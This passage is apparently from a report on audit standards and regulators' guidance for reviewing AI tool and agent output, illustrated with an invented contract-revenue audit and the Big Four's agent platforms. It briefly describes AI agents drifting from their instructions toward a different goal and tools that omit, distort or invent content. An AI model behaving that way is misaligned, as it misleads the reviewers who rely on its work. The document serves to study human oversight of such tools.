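- "Reviewed."
- "Reread 59 contracts chosen at random against the table. No differences."

Either entry, with the senior's name and the date attached, identifies the reviewer for the purposes of AS 1215, but only the second clearly records the extent of her review. If she had reread 20 contracts instead of 59, her manager would see that at once from the second entry and could decide whether it was enough.

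But ISA 230 doesn't clearly require the second entry. Under its application material, the auditor must document what work was reviewed, by whom and when, but each workpaper doesn't need its own evidence of review. A firm could take "extent" to mean only which workpapers the senior looked at, and leave out how closely she looked. On that reading, a bare sign-off satisfies the record-keeping rule in both rulebooks, even though the review behind it doesn't meet the supervision rule.

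Auditors have some reasons to dislike recording more detail. A plaintiff's lawyer can attack a precise entry, and busy people will copy the sentence about 59 contracts from last year's file. Anyone willing to sign for a review that never happened, as BF Borgers' staff did, could also invent a number, but a specific claim is riskier to invent than a vague one. If the system storing the contracts logs who opened each file, an investigator can check in minutes whether the senior opened 59 of them.

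### What the partner answers for

Software affects the partner's duty least, because that duty doesn't depend on who did the work. Under AS 1201, she remains responsible no matter how much help she has. AS 1000 requires auditors to act with "reasonable care and diligence", and a vendor's contract can't relieve them of that duty. ISA 220 (Revised) gives the partner overall responsibility for quality and requires her to be "sufficiently and appropriately involved" throughout the audit, so that she has a basis for judging the team's conclusions.

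A partner who is responsible for audit work can find errors in it only if she is also involved in it. Both sets of standards direct the partner's attention to significant judgments, which is a sensible use of limited time, but this relies on someone on the team recognizing those judgments and bringing them to her.

The 40 distributor contracts, for example, account for $8 million of revenue and let the distributors return unsold goods. Whether the company can record that revenue before the distributors resell the goods is an accounting judgment. A junior reading the contracts might notice the issue and ask about it. If the tool wrongly enters "none" under rights of return for all 40 contracts, the file shows only those entries, and the partner has no judgment to review because nobody noticed that one was needed.

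A reviewer can partly protect herself by asking, before the work starts, which columns in the AI's table of contract terms decide an accounting question and which only record facts. A renewal date is usually just a fact, but "Right of return: none" determines how the company should account for the sale, so someone who understands revenue accounting should read the underlying contracts. The standards don't require this exact step, but it is hard to see how a partner could claim to have reviewed the significant judgments in an AI-processed file without doing something similar.

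ISA 220 (Revised) requires the partner to determine, before she dates the report, that the evidence is sufficient and appropriate. She does this by reviewing the documentation and talking with the team, and she doesn't have to open the contracts herself. If the senior can explain which contracts they read and why they chose them, the partner may have what she needs. Signing without any discussion doesn't meet the requirement. The application material gives some signs that a partner was not involved enough, such as not reviewing the audit plan in time. When an audit relies on AI tools, reviewing the plan is a good chance to catch problems, because a partner who first hears about a tool late in the audit has little time to change how the team checks it.

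### The firm's control over its tools

A firm can find out whether a vendor's November update changed how a tool reads delivery terms, but an audit senior cannot. The standards fit AI best at the firm level. ISQM 1 sets firms the objective that appropriate technological resources be "obtained or developed, implemented, maintained, and used" to support their audits. Its application material mentions matters such as whether the inputs are complete, the application operates as designed and the output suits its purpose. QC 1000 also covers firms' technology.

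The firm's main advantage is that it sees many audits at once. Suppose a firm uses the same contract tool on 300 audits, each with 4,000 contracts, and the tool misses a return clause that appears in 1% of the contracts. On each audit, a senior rereads 59 contracts at random and notices half of the errors in them. Each senior has about a 26% chance of finding at least one missed clause, but across the 300 audits, about 77 seniors would find one.

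If each reviewer who catches the error only corrects her own table, the other 223 teams never hear about the clause. If the firm collects the reports, it will probably know by the end of the first week of reviews that the tool has a problem, and it can tell every team what to look for. A reporting line for small AI errors is therefore one of the more valuable things a firm could build. The figures are invented, and real clients' contracts vary more, but the advantage of pooling reports doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

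The firm's approval of a tool can also do harm if a reviewer infers too much from it. Suppose the firm tests the tool on 500 contracts from many clients, and the tool makes five mistakes, for a score of 99%. If those five contracts were the only ones in the test with a distributor's right of return, the tool missed the clause every time. It would then misread all 40 distributor contracts in the invented audit. The 99% score is accurate, but a senior who sees that the firm has certified the tool may decide that she can reread fewer than 59 contracts.

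A certificate of that sort is itself a kind of sign-off, made once at head office and relied on in hundreds of audits. It does not satisfy ISQM 1 on its own, since firms must also monitor their systems and fix the problems they find. The standards also depend heavily on ranking people by experience. ISQM 1 sets the objective that more experienced team members direct, supervise and review the work of less experienced ones. An AI tool does not fit this ranking, because it may have processed far more contracts than the senior will read in her career and can still make a mistake that a second-year auditor would not.

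### The IAASB's route to guidance

In its *Technology Position Statement* (2024), the IAASB committed to facilitating and, "where appropriate, encouraging the appropriate use of technology" in audits. It planned to introduce principles-based requirements and application material as appropriate. The accompanying *Technology Position Statement Actions* (2024) summarizes eight key actions for doing so.

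The IAASB took up AI-driven tools directly in June 2025, when it started a workstream on how firms apply ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) to technology that is complex, opaque or hard to interpret. Its *Technology Quality Management Workstream* page gives the working hypothesis that the existing standards, with additional IAASB support, could be a robust foundation for managing the new risks. The board was open about this starting point, but it matters when reading the workstream's later conclusions, which ended up close to it.

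In the second half of 2025, the IAASB held eight roundtables around the world. According to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), the 243 participants considered the two standards resilient but wanted more practical help. They reported difficulty judging whether a tool is fit for purpose, monitoring it, documenting its work, training staff, and directing, supervising and reviewing work done with it. Some firms had introduced tiered certification of tools, repeated testing and procedures for reporting odd behavior, but adoption varied significantly.

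Roundtable participants also expected AI to progress from separate tools to agents that orchestrate whole audit processes, with people providing oversight and judgment. They considered a human in the loop "non-negotiable", but this offers limited reassurance because the phrase doesn't specify how closely that person must review the work. It covers both a senior who rereads 59 contracts and one who clicks "approve" on a workpaper she has only skimmed. Such cursory review would become more common if agents perform more of the steps between the invoice and the conclusion.

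Accounting firms seem to have been the largest group at the roundtables, with 93 people. Another 38 came from regulators and audit oversight bodies, and only five were investors or other users of financial statements. Audits are meant for investors, who can't see the workpapers, but these five probably had little influence on the discussion of how closely anyone should check them.

At its December 2025 meeting, the board chose to develop non-authoritative guidance, and a 17-member expert group is now helping with it. The group has members from seven audit firms, including the Big Four, and from the FRC, the Canadian audit regulator and the PCAOB. It also includes software providers, academics and a banker, but no investor organization, although the representative of the international body for securities regulators may speak for investors to some extent. Through its seat, the PCAOB, the US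 regulator, can influence guidance on AI-enabled tools before it has issued any of its own.

Guide 1, published in November 2026, explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes its life cycle and sets out which responsibilities belong to the firm and which to the audit team. It also covers how a firm should assess the risks to quality. The later guides deal with the work itself. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* page, the board plans to publish them in this order:

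- January or February 2027: Guide 2, on firms' quality management before they deploy a tool.
- April or May 2027: Guide 3, on use and oversight within an audit.
- July or August 2027: Guide 4, on monitoring tools and fixing problems after deployment, in a combined edition of all four.

The senior in the invented audit needs Guide 3, but many audits of 2026 accounts will be over before it comes out. Until then she has the general wording of ISA 220 (Revised), whatever guidance her firm gives her and the judgment of a manager who may not have used the tool any longer than she has. Starting with concepts and the firm's duties is a logical order for writing a manual, but it means the person who has to sign gets help later than the people who buy the software. The board may revise Guide 1 as it writes the others, and the dates could change.

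### Where the US rules stand

The PCAOB has been studying generative AI since at least its staff's 2024 conversations. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) reports that an interim agenda in May 2026 still listed a research project on whether technology-based tools required the Board to act. In June, the Board asked the public, for the first time, what it should work on. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reported the revised agendas on 1 October.

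In November, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page still listed technology as a research project, which could lead to a new standard, to guidance or only to more research. The staff were developing standards on letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, breaches of law by clients and whether a company can stay in business. None of these projects was about supervision or documentation, though the fraud project might consider developments in technology, which could matter for forged documents.

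The staff plan one document on AI, which would advise auditors on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in its financial reporting affects the audit and on auditors' own use of it. The National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) explains that the SEC uses this term in place of "artificial intelligence" to comply with Executive Order 14434, and that the underlying legal standards have not changed. The PCAOB gives no date for the guidance.

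A firm with an urgent question can also ask the PCAOB's staff. In June 2026 the PCAOB set up a consultation process to give firms timely and consistent answers, according to its *All About Updates* page. This could be a good way to settle whether a particular record of AI work is adequate, provided the staff share the answer with other firms. The same page announces the departure of the chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, after more than 17 years at the PCAOB. Her former office maintains the standards and would normally write any AI guidance, so losing her experience in the middle of the year has probably made that guidance harder to produce.

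The Board's draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 allows for either guidance or rules. Its three priorities include clarifying expectations and the basis for decisions, and its six goals include modernizing standard-setting, according to WICPA's *PCAOB seeks feedback on 5-year strategic plan* (2026). The Board scheduled a meeting for 19 November to consider adopting the plan.

On 9 June the PCAOB (2026) asked for comments on amending certain provisions of its quality control standard, QC 1000, along with the reporting rule and related forms. The Board adopted amendments on 9 September, and the standard still takes effect on 15 December. The firm's duty to control its tools will therefore take effect under QC 1000 just as teams start the busiest months of their 2026 audits. Of the PCAOB's four duties, this one will be the most useful for catching an error that a tool repeats from client to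 client.

On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published the newest official statement on AI, *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. It covers management's use of AI in preparing accounts, so it does not change what an auditor must do. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's report *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), the SEC's accounting staff see companies using AI mainly for accounting research and document review, with some starting to use it to close and consolidate their books.

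Hohl's main point is that management can't pass its responsibility to a technology vendor. *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观点新媒体, says he also wants companies to strengthen human review where they have not fully established that a system is reliable. They may gradually stop having a person verify every output in real time, but they may not remove human oversight. Hohl calls overreliance on AI tools a failure of human accountability.

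This is a better principle than "the same diligence" because it ties the amount of checking to evidence about the tool. It would also suit auditors. In the invented audit, a contract tool in its first year would get a heavy review, and the senior could read fewer contracts once the firm had measured how many return clauses the tool catches. The risk is that a company or an audit firm takes a year without complaints as proof of reliability, even though the lack of complaints proves very little if nobody has been checking.

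Calling overreliance a failure of accountability is fair to the extent that somebody chose to rely on the tool, but it is less helpful for preventing the problem. A senior with four hours for 59 contracts and a certificate from head office will probably rely on the tool too much, and her employer could have predicted that. Hohl does hold management responsible for how a system is designed, deployed and monitored. An audit firm that applied the same reasoning to itself would examine how much time it gave her before blaming her.

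The statement also matters to auditors because, if the company used AI to read its 4,000 contracts and the auditor uses AI to check the result, both tools may make the same mistake. Suppose each tool misses a return clause one time in ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in one contract in a hundred. If both tools run on the same model, both could miss it in as many as one in ten, and each time the auditor's table would agree with the company's. The PCAOB's planned guidance covers both uses of AI, so it would be a natural place to warn auditors about this.

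### Guidance or binding rules?

The IAASB chose guidance mostly for speed. It can write a guide faster than a standard, update it as tools and practices change, scale it for small firms and coordinate it with other bodies, including the board that sets accountants' ethics standards. SEC staff took a similar view of their own role. Soyoung Ho reported in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that they were considering a set of reminders about appropriate use because AI changes so rapidly. Hohl's statement turned out to be roughly that.

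QC 1000 is good evidence for this argument. The PCAOB began consulting on it in 2019, adopted it in 2024, then postponed it by a year and amended it before any firm had to comply. On the same seven-year timeline, work on a rule about AI tools would have started in 2019, before most auditors had heard of language models. The IAASB's revision of its evidence standard, also under way since 2019, is no faster.

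Regulators also worry about discouraging useful tools. In a speech to one of the PCAOB's advisory groups, the speaker argued that other major regulators were promoting innovation through clear guidance and that the PCAOB should not be "the outlier" that inadvertently held it back (PCAOB, 2025). This concern has some merit, because uncertainty had already kept some auditors from using data analysis, and auditors who don't use a good tool may miss errors too.

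But this is mainly an argument for clarity, and a binding rule can also be clear. In 2024, the firms told PCAOB staff that they did not see the auditing standards as impediments to generative AI. If they are right, a modest addition to the standards probably would not be an impediment either. PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, another speech to an advisory group, says that as AI begins to influence judgments that people used to make, auditors have to work out how to uphold due care, skepticism, independence and accountability. If each firm works that out alone, their answers are likely to be very different.

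The case for rules is that regulators can enforce them. A regulator can sanction a firm for breaking AS 1201 but not for ignoring a guide that creates no requirements. Participants at the IAASB's roundtables asked above all for global consistency. Careful firms are the most likely to follow voluntary guidance. Firms whose reviewers sign off without examining the work will save money by ignoring it, and investors will see no difference between their audit opinions and those of careful firms.

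Guidance could still have some effect in practice. Once Guide 3 describes a decent review of AI output, an inspector can ask why a team did much less, and the team will have to show how it met ISA 220 (Revised) another way. The IAASB is also considering whether complex subjects need a "new" or enhanced form of guidance with a stronger development process. More consultation might make firms take such guidance more seriously, but the guidance would take longer to write, and speed was the main reason for choosing guidance.

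The SEC's position a year ago was more open to change. In *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference*, Hohl (2025) said that his office wanted to identify where existing standards may need to evolve. He was also beginning to explore whether the rules on auditor independence needed updating for AI. The PCAOB staff are now preparing a proposal on independence for early 2027, but have no similar project on supervision. The proposal's published aims mention changes in the audit environment but don't name AI.

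The argument about speed is much stronger against rules that describe a technology than against rules about what the reviewer does. A standard that told auditors how to test a particular kind of language model would be out of date before it took effect. The PCAOB has written rules about the reviewer's work before. An appendix to AS 1201 covers specialists whom the firm employs, such as valuation experts, and has the partner's team evaluate the specialist's methods, assumptions and data. The PCAOB wrote it for cases where the reviewer may know less about the subject than the specialist, and a senior reviewing an AI tool's output will often be in a similar position.

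The most useful binding change might be a small addition to the PCAOB's AS 1215 that requires auditors to document the extent of the review. Both boards could also make clear that "extent" means what the reviewer compared with the original evidence, not which workpapers she opened. The requirement would apply equally to invoices handled by a junior and contracts handled by an AI agent, so it would not need rewriting when the tools change. Honest reviewers would spend another minute on each workpaper. The senior who had read 20 contracts would have to record 20 or knowingly sign a false number.

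## What does adequate review look like when a tool has read the documents?

A senior who has to record what she compared with the original contracts still needs to know which contracts to open and what to look for. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has published two sets of non-binding guidance that come closer to an answer than the auditing standards do. It wrote the newer one for the central teams that build firms' AI tools, so the senior will mostly receive it as instructions from her own firm.

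### The 2025 example: unusual journal entries

In the one worked example in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a tool looks for fraud in an invented retailer's journal entries, the records staff use to post amounts to the accounts. The tool picks out entries that are unusual for that company. A fraud that happens every week may not look unusual, so the firm also runs fixed rules, such as one that flags odd combinations of accounts. The audit team investigates every entry flagged as high-risk and has to understand why the tool picked it.

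In the example, some flagged entries have values that are uncommon for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct, but it also realizes that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the odd ones. It checks those too and finds genuine transactions that were mislabeled. Checking the unflagged entries is a good habit, because a false alarm can show a reviewer where the tool's assumptions about what is normal for the company are wrong.

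The FRC also says the audit file should cover what the tool does, which version the team used, any settings or prompts the team chose, how the team made sure the data were complete and accurate, and how it used the output. The firm can keep the records of development and testing centrally, which is sensible because it avoids repeating the same description of the tool in every audit file.

The exemptions are more doubtful. A team may be able to document less about a research tool if it checks all the outputs against the cited sources. That check catches invented statements but not omissions, because an omission has no citation. The team may not need to mention in the audit file that a tool wrote the first drafts of workpapers, if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without knowing that. But a manager who reads a fluent account of 59 contract checks would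 want to know whether the person who did the checks also wrote the account.

### What changed in 2026

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and agents. The tool in the 2025 example ranks entries for people to investigate, whereas these newer tools read documents and report what is in them, so they can also omit, distort or invent content.

The FRC now treats human review as one of four protections against bad output from an AI tool, along with the tool's design, the firm's tests before releasing it (certification), and the training and rules for staff who use it. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another, so a tool that performs well in tests may need a lighter review.

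Good output can still mislead someone who misunderstands what it covers. For example, a team might ask a tool to find and summarize any leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the contracts in full could miss an obligation that the company should have provided for. An interviewee in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* found this kind of risk particularly tricky, because staff need training in skepticism as well as in the software.

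The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) says the guidance codifies good practice and is not a response to failures that inspectors had found. The FRC's two new examples therefore describe what a careful firm might do, and there is no record yet of how well such reviews catch errors.

### Summarizing board minutes

Auditors read a company's board minutes to learn about risks, such as a lawsuit or a dispute with a large customer. In the first example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarize the minutes.

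The tool numbers the passages in the minutes, summarizes each meeting, looks for themes across the year and then combines the results. The firm prompts the model to cite a numbered passage for each part of the summary and to include matters of uncertain relevance. Auditors can't change the prompts without consulting a central team. Before release, the firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but does not require perfect accuracy.

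The auditor still has to read the minutes herself to check that the tool's summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of its risks.

The tool therefore saves less time than a buyer might hope. *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) reports that on an AICPA webcast, Danielle Supkis-Cheek of the software company Caseware recommended summarizing board minutes as an "easy win", meaning a use that saves time and improves quality. If someone still reads all the minutes, most of that time saving disappears. The benefit is closer to that of a second reader, who may notice a theme the first reader missed.

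The hypothetical firm considered a more complex tool whose summaries might be good enough without anyone reading the minutes. It decided that it was too uncertain whether the models of early 2026 could be that consistent. Firms will probably want to revisit that judgment soon.

The example doesn't specify whether the auditor should read the minutes before or after the summary, and the order could matter. If the summary leaves out a customer dispute, an auditor who reads the summary first may skim the paragraph of the minutes about the dispute because she is looking for the matters on the summary's list. She could instead read the minutes first, write her own list and compare the two. The FRC recommends something similar for AI-generated lists of risks, where the reviewer may form an independent view to compare with the tool's.

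The auditor notes in the audit file that she used the tool to focus her review, how its output informed any further work, and what she concluded about the minutes. The FRC does not ask her to note which minutes she read, so her file could look much the same if she had read only the summary.

### Choosing which contracts to test

The second example is closer to the invented audit. The tool reads a company's contracts and picks the ones with a higher risk of misstated revenue. Auditors then test those contracts in detail.

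The model first extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some are plain facts, such as a refund clause or an unusually long contract. Others require judgment, such as whether the customer takes control of the goods over time, and the model evaluates those separately. The tool then calculates a score for each contract, and those scoring above a cut-off become the sample.

The firm may ask for the wrong terms, the model may miss or misjudge a term, or the weights and cut-off behind the score may be wrong. Before release, accounting specialists help choose the terms and weights. The firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors, with different wording and with each type of risk. It also includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

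After the tool has sorted the contracts, the auditor reviews whether the result is consistent with her understanding of the company. While testing the chosen contracts, she also watches for signs of sorting errors. Nobody has to check the sorting contract by contract.

That first check is useful if the auditor knows the company well. In the invented audit, a senior who didn't know that the company sells through distributors would find the list plausible and wouldn't wonder why it included none of the 40 distributor contracts.

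Staying alert is less useful because the auditor is looking at the wrong contracts. Testing the selected contracts mostly reveals which ones the tool wrongly rated as risky. If the tool misses a refund clause, it gives the contract a lower score, and probably nobody opens it. The FRC relies on certification for this problem and calls performance in testing "a good proxy" for performance on real audits, but that is true only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test.

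The Australian advice is stricter. The AUASB says auditors should check a tool's output for accuracy, for instance when it summarizes documents. It also suggests that teams consider running a new tool alongside other procedures in its first year on an audit. The FRC mentions parallel work only for tools that a firm releases to a few teams before fully certifying them. The Australian approach seems better for a new client, because the firm may have tested the tool thoroughly but never on that client's contracts.

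The FRC has a good argument for tolerating errors, though. It tests whether the audit as a whole is less likely to miss a misstatement than under the alternative procedures. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 contracts contain a right of return. A team that read 60 contracts at random, without a single mistake, would find one or two on average. A tool that missed a tenth of the return clauses would find 90. If the ten it missed were in ordinary contracts, those contracts would cover $500,000 of revenue, far below the tolerable $4 million.

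### Agents that take several steps

The FRC deals with agents through control points, where a person reviews an intermediate result, authorizes an action or chooses what the agent does next. A control point can come when a certain result is ready, before the agent takes a certain action, or after a set amount of time.

An agent's early mistakes can carry through to its conclusion, and information can also become distorted even when each step works as intended. In a long task, the agent may shorten its original instructions to save space until it is pursuing a slightly different goal. The FRC suggests that the system keep a record of its goal and main intermediate results, which a reviewer could also check.

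If an agent tests the invoices in the invented audit, the best control point is probably right after it fetches the shipping records. A person can then check in ten minutes that the file covers the right year and every warehouse. If nobody checks until the end, the reviewer may spend days on differences that come from the wrong file, or see no differences because a warehouse is missing from both files.

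The FRC lists the decisions of the person at a control point among the things that can make the output worse, for example if that person doesn't understand the task or trusts the tool too readily. A "continue" button is a weak control if the person pressing it hasn't seen the intermediate result.

The contract example has no fixed control points for a person. The tool refers a question to the auditor when the model rates its certainty about a clause as too low. This should help with obviously difficult clauses, but it won't help with a clause that the model overlooks or misreads with high confidence. The FRC itself warns elsewhere that models can sound confident when they are wrong.

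### Rereading the 4,000 contracts

The FRC's hypothetical firm uses its tool to decide what people should test. In the invented audit, the auditor relies on the tool's table as evidence for the recorded revenue. The light review in the FRC's example would not be enough here, because the audit depends much more on the tool's output. The FRC likewise says that the confidence an auditor needs in a result depends on how she will use it.

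The senior should also compare the table with the signed contracts and their amendments. The company may have a contract database that looks convenient, but if a similar tool filled it in, agreement between the two tables proves little. She therefore needs to know how the company uses AI. The AICPA's October 2026 practice aid covers the company's use of AI as well as the auditor's (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

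A reasonable review might have five parts. The numbers are invented except for 149, the sample size that supports a 2% limit on the error rate if the reader misses nothing.

| Check | How to find the contracts | Contracts to read in full | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match contracts to customers | Sales ledger | None | A contract the tool never received |
| Search for words such as "return" and "refund" | Text of all 4,000 contracts | None, only the matching clauses | A missed clause with ordinary wording |
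| Read the distributor contracts | Sales department's customer list | 40 | A special term for distributors |
| Read contracts of other customers who sent goods back | Record of returned goods | 30 | A right of return with unusual wording |
| Read a random sample of the rest | Random numbers | 149 | An error nobody thought of |

The word search will turn up many irrelevant clauses, such as those about returning confidential documents, and it will miss a contract that lets the buyer "send back unsold stock". But it covers every contract with readable text, and it doesn't make the same mistakes as the language model. It does the same job as the fixed rules that the FRC's 2025 example combines with its AI tool. Someone has to look separately at any scanned contracts that the software could not convert to text.

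At 15 minutes each, reading 219 contracts in full would take about 55 hours, plus the time for the searches. Reading all 4,000 would take 1,000 hours. A junior could read most of the 219, and the senior could reread some of those and read all the difficult ones. But in an earlier version of this example, the senior had four hours for 59 contracts, which shows how far a budget can fall short of the time needed for a review that would find something.

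A reviewer reading a contract should write down its return and delivery terms before looking at the tool's row for that contract. Otherwise she will probably search for whatever the tool found and stop when she finds it. Reading the contract won't reveal a side letter that a salesman kept out of the file, so the team should also ask some distributors directly what terms they have.

### What an inspector could check

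South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, also issued a 14-page alert in 2025 (SA Accounting Academy, *IRBA Staff Audit Practice Alert 11*). It makes firms fully responsible for the output of their AI tools but, judging by Acts Online's summary, *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), adds little about how to review it. According to the same summary, auditors should document how they exercised skepticism over AI-generated evidence. Skepticism is hard to document directly because it is an attitude, but a reviewer can record what she read and questioned.

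For the contracts, part of that record might look like this:

| Contract | Tool's entry for right of return | Reader's own note, made first | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0812 | None | None. Clause 11 makes all sales final. No amendments. | Nothing further |
| 2107 | None | Unsold stock, within 12 months. Amendment 2, clause 4. | Searched all amendments for the same wording and found 39 more |
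| 3340 | 30 days | 30 days, but only for faulty goods. Clause 9. | Corrected the table and asked whether other entries had the same problem |

An inspector can open contract 2107 at the second amendment and see in a minute whether the note is right. The first row is harder to record well. A reader who copied the tool's "none" would be right about most contracts, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that she checked. The reference to clause 11 shows that she found the relevant part. If a contract has no clause on returns, she can note which pages and amendments she read.

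The file should also show how the team chose the 219 contracts, so that an inspector could pick a few and repeat the work. A long record with no corrections, questions or odd clauses would deserve a closer look, since real contracts usually produce some.

The FRC asks for much less documentation in its contract example. The audit file covers the team's use of the tool, why the tool suited the audit, which contracts it selected and why, and how auditors tested those contracts. The list omits the auditor's check that the result fits her understanding of the company. This is the only routine human check on how the tool sorted the contracts, and without a record of it, an inspector could have trouble telling whether it happened.

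### How much to recheck

None of this guidance specifies how many contracts to reread. The FRC's 2026 examples contain no error rates either, so a firm can't compare its tool with the hypothetical firm's. The FRC leaves firms to use professional judgment on how many errors to tolerate in testing, where to put control points and how thorough the review should be. Setting one number for every tool would be hard, but a worked figure or two would have helped firms see what the FRC considers reasonable.

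A firm's test results can help if they list the wordings tested. A good score supports a smaller random sample for contracts with similar wording. But if none of the test contracts put the return clause in an amendment, the senior should still read all 40 distributor contracts.

The reviewer also needs to know what to do if the tool is unreliable. If she finds several unrelated errors among the 149 random contracts, correcting those rows is not enough, and the team may have to stop relying on the column. The AUASB advises teams to allow enough time for other procedures in case a tool proves ineffective, particularly in its first year. Otherwise, a senior who finds the errors in late January, with no hours left to read more contracts, will be under great pressure to decide that the errors don't matter.

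## How do the large firms organise review of AI output?

Audit firms set their auditors' time budgets, choose their tools and decide when a person first looks at a tool's output. By late 2026, all of the Big Four had described audits in which AI agents prepare much of the work and auditors review it. Most of the public information comes from the firms' own announcements and web pages. None of the four published an error rate with these descriptions, or a figure for how much of an agent's work reviewers have to reopen.

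### EY, Deloitte and PwC

In April, EY (2026) announced that it was building agents into EY Canvas, the platform its 130,000 assurance staff use on about 160,000 audits. It expects AI to support all audit activities by 2028. In August, Alkan's *Audit's not-so-secret agents* reported that the first agents could help to assign tasks, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions with references to sources. Agents that gather evidence and write workpapers were due later in the year. These later agents matter far more to a reviewer, because a badly supported workpaper can put a false conclusion in the audit file.

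In June, Deloitte connected its AI agents into one network within Omnia, the platform for its nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff (Deloitte, 2026). According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia*, the agents extract data, analyze evidence, draft documentation and develop preliminary conclusions for professionals to review. Accounting Today's *Deloitte gives its auditors more agentic AI capacities* reported that an earlier upgrade also lets AI perform an initial review of audit documentation and suggest ways to make it clearer and more consistent.

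AI can therefore draft a workpaper and tidy it before the senior reads it. This could catch a total in the text that differs from the total in a table, but it may also hide signs that a junior has misunderstood something. A junior who doesn't understand a return clause, for example, will often write a muddled paragraph about it, and a good senior will ask what she meant. If software has tidied the paragraph, the misunderstanding is still there, but the senior has less reason to ask.

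PwC expects to use tools like its Evidence Match in nearly every area of substantive testing, including cash, receivables, payables and fixed assets, according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025). Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of PwC's US audits, said an end-to-end, AI-integrated process would be in place for calendar 2026 audits, then added, "That's our hope." Alkan repeated the date nine months later without the caveat. PwC Australia's *AI-native audit* says every audit client will have the full new system in 2028, though a process can be in place long before most audits use it.

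PwC's *Experience beyond numbers*, a page for US clients, promises that professionals make "every judgment, conclusion, and signoff". This makes the professionals responsible but doesn't specify what they must examine first, so a senior who accepts an AI agent's draft after two minutes has also made a conclusion.

### KPMG Clara intelligence

KPMG has given the most detail. In April 2025 it added its first AI agents to Clara, its audit platform, to check expenses against documents and search for unrecorded liabilities. KPMG (2025) called this the next phase of a longer project. The firm then planned to pilot "orchestration agents", which choose other agents for a task and start the next step, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits*.

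On 17 November, KPMG (2026) announced the US rollout of KPMG Clara intelligence, or KCi. Its agents suggest risks, write first drafts of documentation, coordinate requests to the client and automate parts of control testing and sample evaluation. In selected areas, KCi analyzes every transaction and flags unusual ones for auditors to investigate. Auditors direct, supervise and review the agents' work.

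KPMG claims it rolled out KCi to more than 125 US teams and 500 teams globally in 2026. It aims to use KCi in all its private company audits in 2027 and then phase it in for public companies, though it gives no date for the public company rollout. The number of teams with access doesn't show how much of their audit work the agents did. Starting with private companies limits the harm to public investors if something goes wrong, but the PCAOB generally does not inspect those audits, so its inspectors may learn little from the first full year.

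Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's US audit technology chief, described to Adam Zaki of CFO.com how the firm divides work between auditors and AI. In an expense test, auditors used to choose the expenses, ask for the documents, compare them and write a workpaper. Clara's agent now identifies which expenses need testing, reads the documents, runs the test and writes the workpaper. A person then reviews the results. Mackenzie also says auditors guide the process. However, a reviewer who joins only at the end has to check the agent's choice of expenses as well as its arithmetic.

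Mackenzie compares sampling to dropping a bucket in a river, and testing every transaction to placing a filter across it. "You catch everything that flows through," he says. But testing every transaction can still miss errors that are too small for the tool to flag. In the invented audit, the matching tool ignored a $12 error on every invoice.

KPMG says full-population analysis has shortened timelines on some audits by up to three and a half weeks because clients no longer have to retrieve large numbers of supporting documents by hand. This helps clients, but some of those documents come from customers, carriers and banks, so the auditor gives up outside evidence if the software compares only the company's own records. She may not lose any if the software takes the same information directly from a bank or carrier.

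At KPMG, teams can inspect the underlying data, evaluate the AI output and independently corroborate the findings before they add a workpaper to the firm's system of record. This is a sensible point for a human check, but KPMG's wording allows the check without requiring it.

On its page about Clara, KPMG also advertises a "glass-box" system in which agents document their reasoning at every step. A log of what an agent did is more useful than the agent's own explanation. KPMG's UK firm recorded agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, with timestamps, in a trial this year, according to Business Standard's *KPMG finds AI agents ask better questions than human auditors in trial*, which relays a Financial Times report. From such a log, a senior auditor could see whether the agent had opened a contract amendment that gave a distributor a right of return, but she would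 still have to read the amendment to know whether the agent had understood it.

In the trial, KPMG ran more than 100 AI agents on the accounts of a large UK-listed company, alongside the ordinary audit. It did not rely on the agents' work when it approved the accounts. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the AI went much deeper in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In another case, an auditor had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of regulations with the company's documents.

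Running the agents beside a normal audit is a good test because the firm can compare the two sets of answers before it relies on either. Burnet's published remarks don't include the most useful comparison, a count of the errors each side found and missed. KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, but even those may provide few material misstatements to compare, because most companies' accounts contain none.

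### Who approves a tool

An audit senior has neither the time nor the data to test a contract-reading tool properly, so her firm normally certifies it before she uses it. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest UK firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) certified their tools. It is based mostly on what the firms told the regulator in 2024.

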